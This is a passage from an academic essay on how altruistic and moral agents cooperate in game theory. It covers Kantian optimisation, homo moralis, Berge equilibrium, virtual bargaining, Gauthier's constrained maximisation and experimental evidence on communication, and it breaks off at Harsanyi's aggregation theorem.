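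### Who belongs, and which plan

A joint plan needs a group to carry it out and a standard for judging the result, and the people who act are easily confused with the people whose welfare counts. Two people who cooperate perfectly for their own benefit can do great harm to a third. In *The Value of Limited Altruism*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1998) prove a related result about a single group choosing among actions with predictable outcomes. With only two groups, some concern for the other is always better than none, but with three or more, some concern for others can be worse than none. Suppose one option gives three groups 10 each and another gives them 9, 13 and 0. If the first group is selfish, it chooses the first option, for a total of 30. If it counts the second group's welfare at half its own and ignores the third's, it prefers the second option by 15.5 to 15, and the total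 falls to 22.

Regan's theory avoids this because the cooperators aim at the best result for everyone, including people who don't cooperate. They still have to decide whom to rely on. Regan takes his answer from the economist Roy Harrod, who proposed counting people "sufficiently moral to act disinterestedly in this kind of case". Someone can therefore belong to the group for one problem but not another. In Game 2, relying on a defector lowers the total from 6 to 5, while excluding a player who cooperates lowers it from 8 to 5, so an altruist should lean towards trust. Regan concedes that in one odd case, where Poof is willing to cooperate only when Whiff believes that he isn't, whatever Whiff believes will be false.

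Even a group that knows its members may find that more than one plan is best. In Tilley's game, two players who value each other's money equally need only choose matching acts, so there are two best plans, and the players can't choose between them by following the rule "do your part in the best plan". Drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, Regan suggests that they look for cues. Two people who must write the same word, "heads" or "tails", will usually both write "heads". People familiar with baseball who must pick the same player from Ted Williams, Joe DiMaggio and Sandy Koufax will pick Koufax, because he is the only pitcher.

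Without a cue for choosing between equally good plans, people may do better to follow a less valuable plan that they can coordinate on. Suppose two players have three options and get a result worth 2 if both choose the first, 3 if both choose the second or both choose the third, and 0 if they choose differently. If each picks at random between the second and third, the result is worth 1.5 on average, so they should both choose the first. Randomising helps when the best plans require the players to do different things. If the result is worth 3 when both choose A, 0 when both choose B and 4 when they choose differently, each should choose A with probability 4/5, for an average of 3.2.

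### A new rule or a larger agent?

Gold and Colman regard standard game theory as the special case of team reasoning in which the team has one member. The team maximises expected utility in the ordinary way, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't have to change, but the advice to each individual does.

Regan shows that act-utilitarians who keep their own rule can still fail to cooperate, even if they add "follow the cooperative procedure" to their list of possible acts. If Ben selfishly defects in Game 2, the procedure would lead Ann to defect, so she does equally well by defecting without it. The same is true of Ben if Ann selfishly defects. Both can therefore defect without using the procedure, and each will still have chosen one of the best acts on the enlarged list.

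The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that a theory of rational choice should tell people whether to act as individuals or as part of a group, since an individual can see that a group would achieve results she prefers. Gold and Colman reply that this judges the group by the individual's goals, and that anyone who accepts that groups can be agents needs an argument for judging them this way. They compare the individual to a person's preferences at one moment, which may conflict with her longer-term projects and which few people think should automatically win. Gold and Colman conclude that the case for thinking as a group has to come from morality, because instrumental rationality takes both the agent and her goals as given.

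How much this matters depends on how altruistic the players are. With α = 1 in Game 2, each player also maximises her own utility by doing her part, provided the other does hers. The joint plan determines what each should do where separate maximisation does not, and no one has to act against her own preferences. With α = 1/2 in Game 1, the best joint plan is still for both to cooperate, but a player who expects the other to keep to the plan would prefer to defect. The donors who care most about malaria and rainforests face the same temptation. To keep to the plan without a contract, they need a reason to think as "we" that is not already in their utilities.

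## The view that each should choose by universal rules or imagined bargains

According to several theories, a half-hearted altruist in Game 1 has a reason to cooperate even if she doesn't think of herself as part of a team. On some of these theories, she should choose the act she would want everyone to choose. On others, she should keep the bargain the players would have made if they had been able to talk.

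### Doing what one would have everyone do

The economist John Roemer models cooperation by changing how people choose while leaving their preferences as they are. In *How We Cooperate*, Roemer (2019) argues that people who cooperate take the actions they would like others to take. He calls this Kantian optimisation, after Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on a maxim one could will to be a universal law.

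When the players are in identical positions, each chooses the action that would give her the most if everyone took it. In Game 1, she gets 3 if everyone cooperates and 1 if everyone defects, so she cooperates. In Game 2 the figures are 4 and 3, so she cooperates again. In Game 3 they are 2 and 3, so she defects. Two egoists who choose this way reach the better outcome in all three games, and Roemer concludes that cooperation doesn't require altruism.

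More generally, a combination of acts is a Kantian equilibrium if no player would like everyone to change in the same way. Roemer (2018) notes that when people's preferences differ, there is usually no single act that each would most like everyone to take. He therefore also defines a multiplicative version for cases where people choose amounts, such as hours of work on a shared project. The amounts are in equilibrium if nobody would like to multiply them all by the same factor. He proves that these equilibria are Pareto efficient in strictly monotone games, where each person's payoff always rises, or always falls, as the others do more.

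When each person's payoff rises with others' contributions and everyone contributes something, no change from a Kantian equilibrium can make one person better off and nobody worse off. Suppose some other set of amounts did so, and that the person whose hours are multiplied by the largest factor goes from one hour to two. If everyone doubled their hours instead, she would still work two hours, and everyone else would work at least as much as in the alternative. If anyone works more, she is better off than in the alternative, so she would have wanted everyone to double. If nobody does, the alternative is itself a doubling, and whoever gains from it would have wanted it. Either way, the original amounts were not a Kantian equilibrium.

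Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, reports Jon Elster's objection that Kantian optimisation is a form of magical thinking, because the agent acts as if her choice could make others choose the same way. The evidential reasoner of the previous section cooperated in Game 1 if she put the probability that the other player would match her above 5/7. A Kantian chooses as if that probability were 1, whatever she believes. Roemer denies that this is irrational. The rule does not require a false belief, but an egoist who follows it needs some reason to ignore what she correctly believes about the other player.

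### Homo moralis

Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, study people who are only partly Kantian. An agent they call *homo moralis* has the utility

(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player copied her act,

where κ, her degree of morality, lies between 0 and 1. An egoist has κ = 0. The other player's payoff doesn't appear anywhere in the formula, so a moralist need not be altruistic at all.

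If the other player cooperates, cooperating gives her R. Defecting gives her (1 − κ)T + κP, because both would get P if the other copied her. She therefore cooperates with a cooperator if κ is at least (T − R)/(T − P). By the same reasoning, she cooperates with a defector if κ is at least (P − S)/(R − S).

| | Cooperate with a cooperator if κ is at least | Cooperate with a defector if κ is at least |
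|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Game 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Game 3 | 3/2 | 3/2 |

Cooperating is dominant in Game 1 when κ exceeds 1/2 and in Game 2 when it exceeds 3/4. In Game 3 she always defects because κ cannot exceed 1, and this is the better result for both.

Morality differs most from altruism in Game 2, where two altruists with α = 1 can get stuck at mutual defection. A moralist with κ = 0.8 who is sure the other will defect still gets 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 by cooperating and only 3 by defecting, so two such players cannot get stuck there. Alger and Weibull find more generally that morality, unlike altruism, can eliminate inefficient equilibria in coordination games.

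In Game 2, a small amount of morality does less to support cooperation than a small amount of altruism. Two players with κ = 0.3 are certain to defect, whereas mutual cooperation is at least an equilibrium for two altruists with α = 0.3. Alger and Weibull show that altruism has this advantage whenever a cooperator loses more from her partner's defection (R − S) than a defector does (T − P). These losses are 4 and 2 in Game 2. In Game 1 they are 3 and 4, and morality has the lower threshold.

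That advantage in Game 1 exists only if each player must choose a single act. If a moralist can randomise, and imagines the other player copying her *probabilities*, she needs a κ of at least 2/3 to cooperate for certain with a cooperator, which is also the altruist's threshold. With κ = 0.6, she prefers to cooperate with probability 5/6. A small chance of defecting lowers the imagined pair's average payoff only slightly, because they still average 2.5 each when only one of them defects. Randomising doesn't change the thresholds for Games 2 and 3.

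A moralist still maximises separately from others, so this account, unlike Roemer's, keeps the maximising rule and changes the utility function. Alger and Weibull describe her motive as partly one of duty, since she cares about something other than the results of her act. To fit her into expected-utility theory, we have to include her act in the description of each outcome, as Broome did for the mother who tossed a coin. Alger and Weibull also cite their earlier work, in which natural selection favours such preferences.

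### Berge equilibrium

In a Berge equilibrium, which Claude Berge introduced in 1957, the other players cannot raise any player's payoff by changing their acts, whereas in a Nash equilibrium no player can raise their own payoff by changing their own act. Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, compare Berge's condition to the Golden Rule and call it strategic altruism.

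In all three games, a player does better if the other cooperates, whatever she does herself, so mutual cooperation is the only Berge equilibrium in each. That is the right result in Games 1 and 2, but in Game 3 it gives the players 2 each when they could have had 3. They make the same mistake as Szabó and Szolnoki's lovers, who care only about each other's income.

Savva and colleagues ask whether a planner could make use of such altruism. She doesn't know people's preferences, so she designs a procedure in which everyone sends a message and the messages determine the outcome. She wants its equilibria to produce every outcome she approves of and no others, whatever people's preferences are. Savva and colleagues prove that if people may rank the options in any strict order, and the planner never approves an outcome when there is another that everyone prefers, the only goal she can achieve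 through Berge equilibria is to always give one fixed person their favourite outcome. She has better options with Nash equilibria and three or more self-interested people.

One of those options is the "king-maker" rule, under which Ann names either Ben or Cat, and whoever she names chooses the outcome. The planner approves of Ben's favourite and of Cat's. Suppose Ben's favourite is *a*, which Cat likes least, and Cat's is *b*, which Ann likes least. Some Berge equilibrium must then produce *b*. In that equilibrium, given Ann's message, the others cannot get her anything better than *b*. Every other outcome is better for her, so her message must guarantee *b* whatever the others send. For the same reason, Cat's message in the equilibrium that produces *a* must guarantee *a*. But Ann and Cat could send these two messages together, and the outcome cannot be both *a* and *b*, so the two equilibria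 cannot both exist.

The theorem holds only under certain conditions. If the options are ways of pairing people up, and everyone's worst outcome is to stay single, a planner can use Berge equilibria to get the stable pairings, in which no two people would leave their partners for each other. The theorem applies to people who follow Berge's rule, not to people who each maximise an altruistic utility. It doesn't affect how the rule performs in the three games, where the payoffs are known and nobody is designing a procedure.

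### Virtual bargaining

Two people who cannot talk may still be able to work out what they would have agreed. The psychologists Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater, who have also tested the idea in experiments, call this virtual bargaining. A player who reasons this way goes through roughly these steps:

1. List the deals that the players could make.
2. Work out what would happen if they made none.
3. Work out which deal they would reach if they could talk.
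4. If the answer should be obvious to both, do her part.

The third step needs a theory of bargaining. The best-known candidate is the solution John Nash proposed in 1950, which selects the deal that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the players' utilities under the deal and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities without one. Nash proved that this is the only solution that meets four conditions:

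- No other deal would make one player better off without making the other worse off.
- If the players' positions are identical, they get the same.
- Changing the zero or the unit of either player's utility makes no difference.
- Removing deals that the players would not have chosen makes no difference.

Because of the third condition, the solution needs no common scale for comparing people's utilities. If we double all of Ann's utilities, every product doubles, so the same deal still has the largest product.

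In Game 1, egoists would get 1 each without a deal. Mutual cooperation gives each a gain of 2, for a product of 4. Tossing a coin over who defects gives each an expected gain of 1.5, for a product of 2.25, so they would agree to cooperate. In Game 2, they would get 3 each without a deal, and only mutual cooperation gives both more. In Game 3, no possible deal improves on 3 each, so they would both defect.

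The imagined bargain gives the right answer in all three games, but egoists in Games 1 and 2 have no reason to keep it, since defecting is still dominant for them. Two full altruists in Game 2 lacked only a reason to expect each other to cooperate, and the imagined bargain gives them one. The effect is much like that of team reasoning, except that each player asks what she would accept for herself.

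### Constrained maximisation

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that even egoists should keep such bargains. He contrasts a straightforward maximiser, who always chooses the act with the highest expected utility, with a constrained maximiser, who will do her part in a joint strategy on two conditions. The strategy must be fair and, if everyone followed it, better for her than if everyone maximised separately. She must also expect that following it will leave her better off than if everyone maximised separately, given how others are likely to act.

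Suppose she thinks the other player is a constrained maximiser with probability p and will otherwise defect. In Game 1, she expects 3p from cooperating and would get 1 if both maximised separately, so she cooperates if p is above 1/3. In Game 2, 4p must exceed 3, so she cooperates if p is above 3/4. In Game 3, no joint strategy is better for her than mutual defection.

Gauthier argues that it is rational to *become* a constrained maximiser, because others will cooperate only with people they can trust, and that it is therefore rational to act like one. He does not claim that cooperating maximises the agent's utility once the other's choice is settled. Parfit objected to the inference from becoming a constrained maximiser to acting like one. If a rich eccentric pays someone $1,000 to acquire a habit of burning any banknote she finds, acquiring the habit may be rational, but it doesn't follow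 that burning the next banknote is rational. Most people have also never bargained with the strangers they meet, so they have not made the agreement that Gauthier wants them to keep.

The argument also assumes that people can tell whether others are disposed to cooperate. Gauthier thinks people are "translucent" enough for this, but an egoist who is good at faking trustworthiness gets the benefits of cooperation without the constraint. People with little to offer also get little protection. Suppose Ann can gain 3 by damaging Ben's harvest, at a cost to him of 10, and Ben can offer her at most 2 to leave it alone. If Ann is an egoist, she damages the harvest because she gains more from that than from any bargain Ben can offer. Gauthier forbids bargainers to better themselves by making others worse off, but this rule applies only to people who intend to cooperate with each other.

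This last problem is less serious for altruists. If Ann's altruism weight α is above 0.3, then 10α is more than 3, so she leaves the harvest alone without any bargain. Because altruists already care about one another, they can use an imagined bargain just to coordinate.

The table shows the payoff to each player when both follow the same rule, with full altruists who maximise separately for comparison:

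| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate maximisation, α = 1 | 3 | 4 or 3 | 3 |
| Kantian equilibrium | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| *Homo moralis*, κ = 0.8 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Berge equilibrium | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Virtual bargain, if both keep it | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Constrained maximisers who recognise each other | 3 | 4 | 3 |

### What counts as doing the same

The universal rules do well in these games partly because the players' positions are identical and the best outcome has them both choosing the same act. Della and Jim, however, need one of them to sell and the other to keep. If both follow a rule that prescribes a single act, they either both sell or both keep. The best shared rule has each sell with probability 1/2, so exactly one of them sells only half the time.

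Istrate discusses a larger example, Douglas Hofstadter's "Platonia dilemma", in which 20 people may each submit their name for a prize and someone wins only if nobody else submits. The best common rule is to submit with probability 1/20, which gives only about a 38% chance that anyone wins. If the players could share random numbers, they could pick one winner every time, but this requires communication. Istrate also proves that finding the best common probabilities is NP-hard even in symmetric two-player games, so no known method is fast for every large game.

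When people's positions differ, it may be unclear what counts as doing the same. In the earlier example, one donor cares most about malaria and the other about rainforests. If the first donor thinks of her act as "funding malaria" and imagines the other doing the same, malaria gets both grants, which is worth 6 to her. Both funding clean water would be worth only 4, so she funds malaria. The other donor funds rainforests for the same reason, and each ends up with 3. But if they think of the act as "funding one's favourite cause", both doing it is worth only 3 to each, so they both choose clean water and get 4.

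Describing acts by the agent's own preferences isn't always better. In a game that Istrate takes from Roemer, two friends prefer different concerts. If they go to one together, the friend who prefers it gets 3 and the other gets 2. If each goes to their own favourite, they get 1 each, and if each goes to the other's, they get nothing. If they compare "go to your favourite" with "go to the other's favourite", they choose the first and end up at separate concerts with 1 each. Roemer counts this as a Kantian equilibrium, but Istrate finds that unintuitive, since both would do better by going to either concert together.

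Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium*, show that the same difficulty arises when people choose amounts. In their example, two countries benefit equally from their combined emission cuts but pay for their own, and country 1 can make cuts more cheaply. Each country would like neither to raise nor to lower everyone's effort in proportion, but effort could mean the size of the cuts or the money spent on them:

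| | Cuts (1, 2) | Spending (1, 2) | Payoff (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate maximisation | 1.61, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.50 | 1.50, 1.80 |
| Kantian, scaling the cuts | 2.15, 1.56 | 1.52, 1.88 | 2.19, 1.83 |
| Kantian, scaling the spending | 2.23, 1.46 | 1.66, 1.66 | 2.03, 2.03 |

Both countries do better under either Kantian outcome than if they maximise separately. But country 1 does better if they scale the cuts, and country 2 if they scale the spending. Describing their actions as cuts or as spending makes no difference to the equilibrium for separate maximisers, because changing the units doesn't change what a country can achieve alone. According to Sloev and Lianos, Itai Sher argued in 2020 that Kantian equilibrium needs a morally privileged way of measuring what people do. Roemer accepted that the measure matters but regards choosing it as part of the moral content of the theory. That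 seems a fair reply about what cooperation involves, but it means that countries cannot use the rule to settle a dispute about their fair shares.

Country 2 gains only 0.03 when the countries scale their cuts, and greater inequality can eliminate such gains. *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (2026) identifies a threshold of inequality beyond which Kantian cooperation no longer makes everyone better off than separate maximisation, so people would not adopt it voluntarily. Redistributing resources beforehand can remove this barrier.

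One way to deal with unequal positions is for people to imagine not knowing which position they will occupy. *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) applies this "veil of ignorance" to *homo moralis*. Two people are equally likely to be the buyer or the seller of an item. Before learning their roles, each decides what price she would ask as the seller and the most she would pay as the buyer. They trade only if the seller's price is no higher than the buyer's limit.

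Suppose the item costs the seller 2 and is worth 10 to the buyer. Two egoists may each ask for 12 and refuse to pay more than 1. They never trade, and neither can gain by changing alone. Now suppose one of them cares even slightly about what would happen if the other copied her. She can ask for 6 and be willing to pay 6. This costs her nothing, because she still won't trade with her actual partner, but she *would* trade with someone who copied her. The outcome without trade is therefore no longer an equilibrium. Rivero-Wildemauwe proves that trade is then certain whichever role each person gets, as long as neither is completely Kantian. (If one pure Kantian settles on 6 and the other on 4, the first cannot sell to the second, and neither cares.)

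Even the slightest morality is enough for full efficiency when every trade is socially desirable. If only sellers know the quality of their goods and some goods cost more than they are worth, full efficiency requires a high degree of morality. Altruists do worse, and may fail to trade efficiently even with a substantial degree of altruism. Behind the veil of ignorance, however, a person who might be either buyer or seller averages the payoffs of the two roles. This requires measuring both payoffs on a common scale, which the Nash bargaining solution does not need.

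### More than one bargain

Imagined bargains don't require people to do the same thing, but they do require people to imagine the same bargain. Suppose Ann can help Ben at a cost of 1 to herself and a benefit of 2 to him, and Ben can help Ann at a cost of 1 to himself and a benefit of 5 to her. If they make no deal, neither helps. Ann helps for certain under each of these solutions, but they differ on what Ben should do:

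- The Nash solution has Ben always help. Ann gains 4 and Ben gains 1, for a product of 4.
- Gauthier's solution equalises the share of their largest possible gain that each gives up. Ann could gain at most 4.5 without making Ben worse off than having no deal, and Ben at most 1.8. If Ben helps with probability 0.8, Ann gains 3 and Ben 1.2, so each gives up a third.
- Equal gains require Ben to help with probability 1/2, so that each gains 1.5.

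There are arguments for each solution, and people cannot agree on which to use without communicating. The answer also depends on whether they imagine bargaining before or after they know their roles. If neither knew who would be Ann and who would be Ben, both would want Ben to help every time, because that gives the highest average.

The disagreement disappears if both have α = 1, because each then wants the largest total and Ben should always help. So the choice between bargaining solutions matters most for people who only partly care about each other. But even full altruists can face several equally good deals. Della and Jim might both agree that one of them should sell, and would probably have tossed a coin to decide who, but imagining a toss doesn't settle which of them sells.

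Kantians have a similar problem. In one of Istrate's games, two players get 5 each if both choose C or both choose E, but if one chooses C and the other E, one gets 1 and the other 2. He shows that in symmetric games where matching is best, k people who pick at random among r equally good acts may get as little as 1/rᵏ⁻¹ of what they could have had. For four people and three acts, this is 1/27.

### Partners who follow another rule

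A strict Kantian cooperates in Game 1 even with someone she knows to be an egoist, as Bacharach's team reasoner does. She also cooperates with the egoist in Game 2, which the team reasoner does not do, and this lowers the total payoff. A moralist with κ above 3/4 makes the same mistake, and the reason she makes it is also the reason she cannot get stuck in mutual defection with another moralist. Neither the Kantian's rule nor this moralist's is adaptable in Regan's sense.

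When players choose amounts, a Kantian has another way to respond to an egoist. *Moral Geometry* (2026) considers a lone Kantian who can choose the scale on which she imagines everyone changing their amounts. Her choice of scale affects the equilibria even though the payoffs stay the same, and she can use it to restrain herself more in some situations than in others. This gives her some protection against the egoist, but she is then choosing her principle for its strategic effects, and the question "what if everyone did the same?" no longer constrains her much.

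Istrate explores a more direct solution, in which the agents are computer programs that can read each other's code. A program can then make its cooperation conditional on the other agent running the same program. But it isn't clear whether two programs that behave identically but are written differently should count as the same, and his definition covers only games in which everyone has the same acts available. There may also be infinitely many such equilibria. And an agent who can read another's code learns as much as she would from a truthful conversation, so this no longer addresses players who must choose without communicating.

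## Does communication remove the problem? Experiments with people

People can't read each other's code, but they can talk. If altruists do badly only because they can't bargain, talking should remove much of the problem. If they do badly because each maximises separately, talking should help only when it changes what each person expects the other to do, and it should not help players who have a dominant act.

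### How much talk helps

Experimenters mostly study this question with social dilemmas, games such as the prisoner's dilemma in which each person earns more by not contributing, but everyone earns more if all contribute than if none do. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, reviewed 35 years of prisoner's dilemma experiments and found that pure self-interest usually fails to explain the results. It is worst at explaining the role of language, because egoists in a one-shot dilemma should ignore anything their partner says, and the participants clearly didn't.

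Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates of the effect of communication on cooperation. On average, communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages, and it was stronger in larger groups.

In *Institutions and Cooperation*, a larger review of six decades of research, Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024) estimated the average effect of communication at 0.46, based on 191 comparisons from 76 studies. If 40% of people cooperate without talking, the usual conversion gives about 61% with an effect of that size and 81% with Balliet's average. The effect varies widely. The 95% prediction interval for a new comparison runs from −0.69 to 1.62, so in some settings talking may do nothing or even reduce cooperation.

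These figures mostly concern cheap talk, which costs nothing and binds nobody. In theory, a binding agreement should do much better, since even two egoists in Game 1 would sign one. The nearest comparison in the review is with punishment, where participants can lose money after a round. Its average effect was 0.60, with a confidence interval that overlaps the one for communication. Punishment is not a contract, and the two averages come from different sets of studies, but non-binding talk seems to have much of the effect of changing the payoffs.

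Jin and colleagues also found that communication helps more when people's interests conflict more. They measure harmony of interests by (R − P)/(T − S), which is 0.4 in Game 1 and 0.2 in Game 2. Their estimate implies that the effect of communication is about 0.2 standard deviations larger in Game 2.

### What a conversation changes

He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, tried to find out why talk works. Pairs of people in Amsterdam played a prisoner's dilemma once for money, with T = 12, R = 8, P = 4 and S = 0. Some chose before meeting their partner. Others first sat together in silence for ten seconds, talked for two minutes without making promises, or talked for two minutes about anything they liked. The results cover 276 people:

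| | Chose before meeting | Silent meeting | Talk, no promises | Free talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 21% | 24% | 43% | 77% |
| Pairs in which both cooperated | 4% | 8% | 22% | 68% |
| Pairs in which both defected | 61% | 60% | 36% | 14% |
| Average estimate of the chance that the partner would cooperate | 38% | 37% | 55% | 70% |

Seeing the other person made almost no difference. The content of the conversation mattered, as in *How communication increases interpersonal cooperation in mixed-motive situations*, where only talk about the task raised cooperation.

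In the free-talk condition, 61 of the 74 participants made a promise, and 54 of those 61 cooperated. Of the 13 who made no promise, only 3 cooperated. Promising may bind people who dislike lying, or cooperative people may be more willing to promise. An experiment by Ismayilov and Potters, cited by He and colleagues, favours the second explanation. It used a different game, in which people tended to keep their promises even when they knew the other player had never received them.

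To separate the two, He and colleagues looked at how cooperation rose with people's estimates of their partner in the three conditions without promises. This relationship predicts 62% cooperation for the estimates people gave after talking freely, which is 15 percentage points below the actual rate. They credit that difference, about a quarter of the total gain, to people feeling bound by their own promises, and the rest to people's judgements of their partners. Those judgements were partly accurate. After free talk, people's estimates were on average 37 points higher for partners who went on to cooperate than for partners who went on to defect. The gap was 16 points when promises were forbidden, and close to zero after a silent meeting.

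This division assumes that people's estimates caused their choices. Someone who has decided to defect might justify it by saying she expects her partner to defect too, and the participants stated their final estimates only after choosing. But such excuses would not explain why the estimates tracked what partners did.

Some participants tried to bargain even when the rules forbade it. In the silent condition, eight pairs used signs, and three exchanged identity cards, which gave them a makeshift way to commit themselves. The results reported by He and colleagues exclude these pairs.

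### Altruism or expectations?

In the Amsterdam game, each player in effect chooses between keeping 4 and giving the other player 8, and the other's choice doesn't change either amount. An agent with altruism weight α should therefore give whenever α is at least 1/2, whatever she expects the other player to do. *Homo moralis* should also ignore her expectations here, and cooperate whenever κ is at least 1/2.

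The participants did not behave like either. Almost none of those who thought their partner very unlikely to cooperate did so themselves, and nearly all of the most confident did. At least two of the accounts in earlier sections predict this pattern:

- A person who dislikes inequality can be an ordinary separate maximiser. With the envy of 1 and guilt of 0.6 used earlier for the Super Bowl ticket, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 8 to her and defecting 4.8. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −12 and defecting 4. She cooperates if she thinks the chance that her partner will cooperate is above 5/6.
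- Gauthier's constrained maximiser gets 4 if both players maximise separately, so she cooperates if she thinks the chance that her partner is also a constrained maximiser is above 1/2.

One of them has an unusual utility function and the other follows an unusual rule, but both cooperate only with people they trust, so an observer could not tell which was which from their choices in this game.

He and colleagues also measured altruism directly, by having each participant make 24 choices between ways of dividing money with someone else. They classed about a quarter of the participants as social and the rest as selfish. Among people who chose before meeting their partner, selfish participants cooperated much less than social ones. In the other conditions the difference was much smaller or absent. So altruism towards strangers predicts cooperation better when people know nothing about their partner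 than after they have met.

Other research supports the same conclusion, though less directly. Hashidate cites Gill and Rosokha's 2024 finding that beliefs about a partner strongly predict cooperation and become more accurate with experience. But their participants played a repeated game of indefinite length, in which even an egoist has reason to cooperate with someone who will reciprocate. Hashidate also cites a 2021 study by Hedegaard and colleagues, who found that people's preferences about dividing money are stable across games and over time. If so, two minutes of conversation is unlikely to have made the participants in Amsterdam much more altruistic.

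A 2024 meta-analysis by Gächter and colleagues confirmed that cooperation also varies systematically with two payoff differences, the temptation to defect on a cooperator (T − R) and the loss from cooperating with a defector (P − S).

This evidence favours the defenders of expected utility on one point. They said that the problem in Game 2 was the altruists' pessimistic beliefs rather than their rule, and a conversation does change such beliefs. Suppose people in Game 2 cooperated at the same rates as in Amsterdam. A separate maximiser with α = 1 should cooperate only if her partner's chance of cooperating is at least 1/4. She should therefore defect on a partner she hasn't met (21% cooperate) and cooperate after a conversation, even one without promises (43% cooperate).

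The evidence can't settle the cases with dominant acts, because an experimenter controls the money but not the utilities. When two people cooperate after talking, Jamison would conclude that their utilities never formed a prisoner's dilemma, while Gauthier could conclude that they did and that the players constrained themselves. The donors who care most about malaria and rainforests face a dilemma in utilities, which an experimenter can't reproduce just by offering payments, since participants may also care about fairness, their promises or their partner.

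### Coordinating without talk

Other experiments examine how people choose when they cannot communicate. In *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) tested whether players reason as a team. They ran one experiment with lifelike stories and one with abstract games, both designed so that a team reasoner would choose differently from someone pursuing her own payoff. In both experiments, most players preferred the team's strategy.

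A comment, *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory*, objects that the stories used "decomposable" games, in which each act adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff whatever the other player does. The Amsterdam game is also decomposable. In such a game, a person who values both payoffs equally makes the same choice as a team reasoner, who asks what "we" should do, so the first experiment cannot distinguish altruists from team reasoners. The comment accepts that the second experiment supports team reasoning better than it supports Nash equilibrium, but suggests that only some players were team reasoners and the others followed cognitive hierarchy theory.

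On that theory, people differ in how many steps ahead they think. The simplest players follow an impulse or choose at random, the next group choose the best reply to them, and so on. In Game 2 with α = 1, this leads to the same choice as team reasoning, because cooperating is the best reply to a partner who picks at random. To tell the two theories apart, an experimenter needs a game like the earlier one with three options, where matching on the first is worth 2 and matching on the second or third is worth 3. Team reasoners without any cue choose the first. Someone who expects her partner to pick at random avoids the first, because its expected value is 2/3 and that of either other option is 1. A player who expects to meet someone who reasons this way also avoids it.

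Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested team reasoning against cognitive hierarchy theory in one-shot coordination games. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Drawing also on answers to a questionnaire, they concluded that how people reason depends on the context of the decision. If so, a high rate of coordination in one game is weak evidence that the same people would reason as a team in another.

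Evidential reasoning is another rival to team reasoning as an explanation. If each player assumes that the other will choose as she does, both will choose "high" in a Hi-Lo game without team reasoning. Replying to their critics in *Team reasoning and collective rationality*, Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) say that this explanation fails when the best plan treats the players differently. For example, suppose Ann and Ben each get 4 if Ann chooses A and Ben chooses B, 3 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Players who assume that their choices will match compare only "both A" with "both B", so they choose A and get 3. A team reasoner also considers the plan worth 4. The reply relies more on an intuition about which choice seems obvious in such games than on a measurement of what people choose. Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), in *Explaining strategic coordination*, still counted cognitive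 hierarchy theory, team reasoning and this kind of projection among the plausible explanations.

Even a decisive result would not settle the argument about rationality. If experiments proved that nearly everyone reasons as a team in Hi-Lo games, a separate maximiser could accept the finding, predict from it that her partner will choose "high", and choose "high" herself. The axioms alone could not give her that prediction. The finding would not show that her own way of reasoning was mistaken, because a way of reasoning can be common without being correct.

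### Which compromise people endorse

Virtual bargaining works only if people imagine the same bargain. That is easier to test when several deals are possible and the theories rank them differently.

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to judge such deals as outsiders. Participants read about three health proposals, each with different benefits for three equally large groups, and picked the "best compromise". In one scenario, a proposal would cut the average cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The first has the larger sum of benefits (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). When the larger sum and the larger product belonged to different proposals, people strongly preferred the one with the larger product, which Nash's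 solution also selects if no deal means no benefit.

This is mildly encouraging for virtual bargaining, since it suggests many people would think of the same deal. The two methods also usually agree. When Moore and colleagues limited the benefits to 1, 51 or 101, the sum and the product picked different proposals in only 162 of 19,657 scenarios. With benefits drawn at random between 1 and 101, they differed about 17% of the time.

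But the participants had nothing at stake, and none of them had to guess what anyone else would accept. The question also asked for a *compromise*. Someone could think the equal proposal is the better compromise and still think a government should choose the one with the larger total.

The result also doesn't show that people object to adding up welfare. Moore and colleagues note that maximising the product of the benefits is equivalent to maximising the sum of their logarithms. A person who thinks the first $50 does a group more good than the next $50 might therefore choose the equal proposal because she adds up welfare. She doesn't need to think the value of each extra dollar falls as fast as a logarithm implies. If welfare rises with the square root of the saving, the equal proposal has the larger sum, at 21.4 against 21.1.

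## How to add up utilities that already count other people

An outsider who picks a compromise for other people, as the participants in Moore and colleagues' study did, doesn't have to coordinate with anyone. A government or a charity's trustees can be in the same position. Such a planner only needs a rule for combining several people's utilities into one ranking. The rule is hard to choose when those people are altruists, because their utilities already include other people's payoffs.

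### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi, whose planner Diamond later criticised for ignoring fair chances, showed that a few premises leave little choice about the rule. In a common version there are three:

- Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- The planner's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- If everyone likes one lottery at least as much as another, so does the planner, and if somebody also strictly prefers it, the planner strictly prefers it too. Economists call this the strong Pareto condition.

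The planner must then rank lotteries by the expected value of a weighted sum,

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

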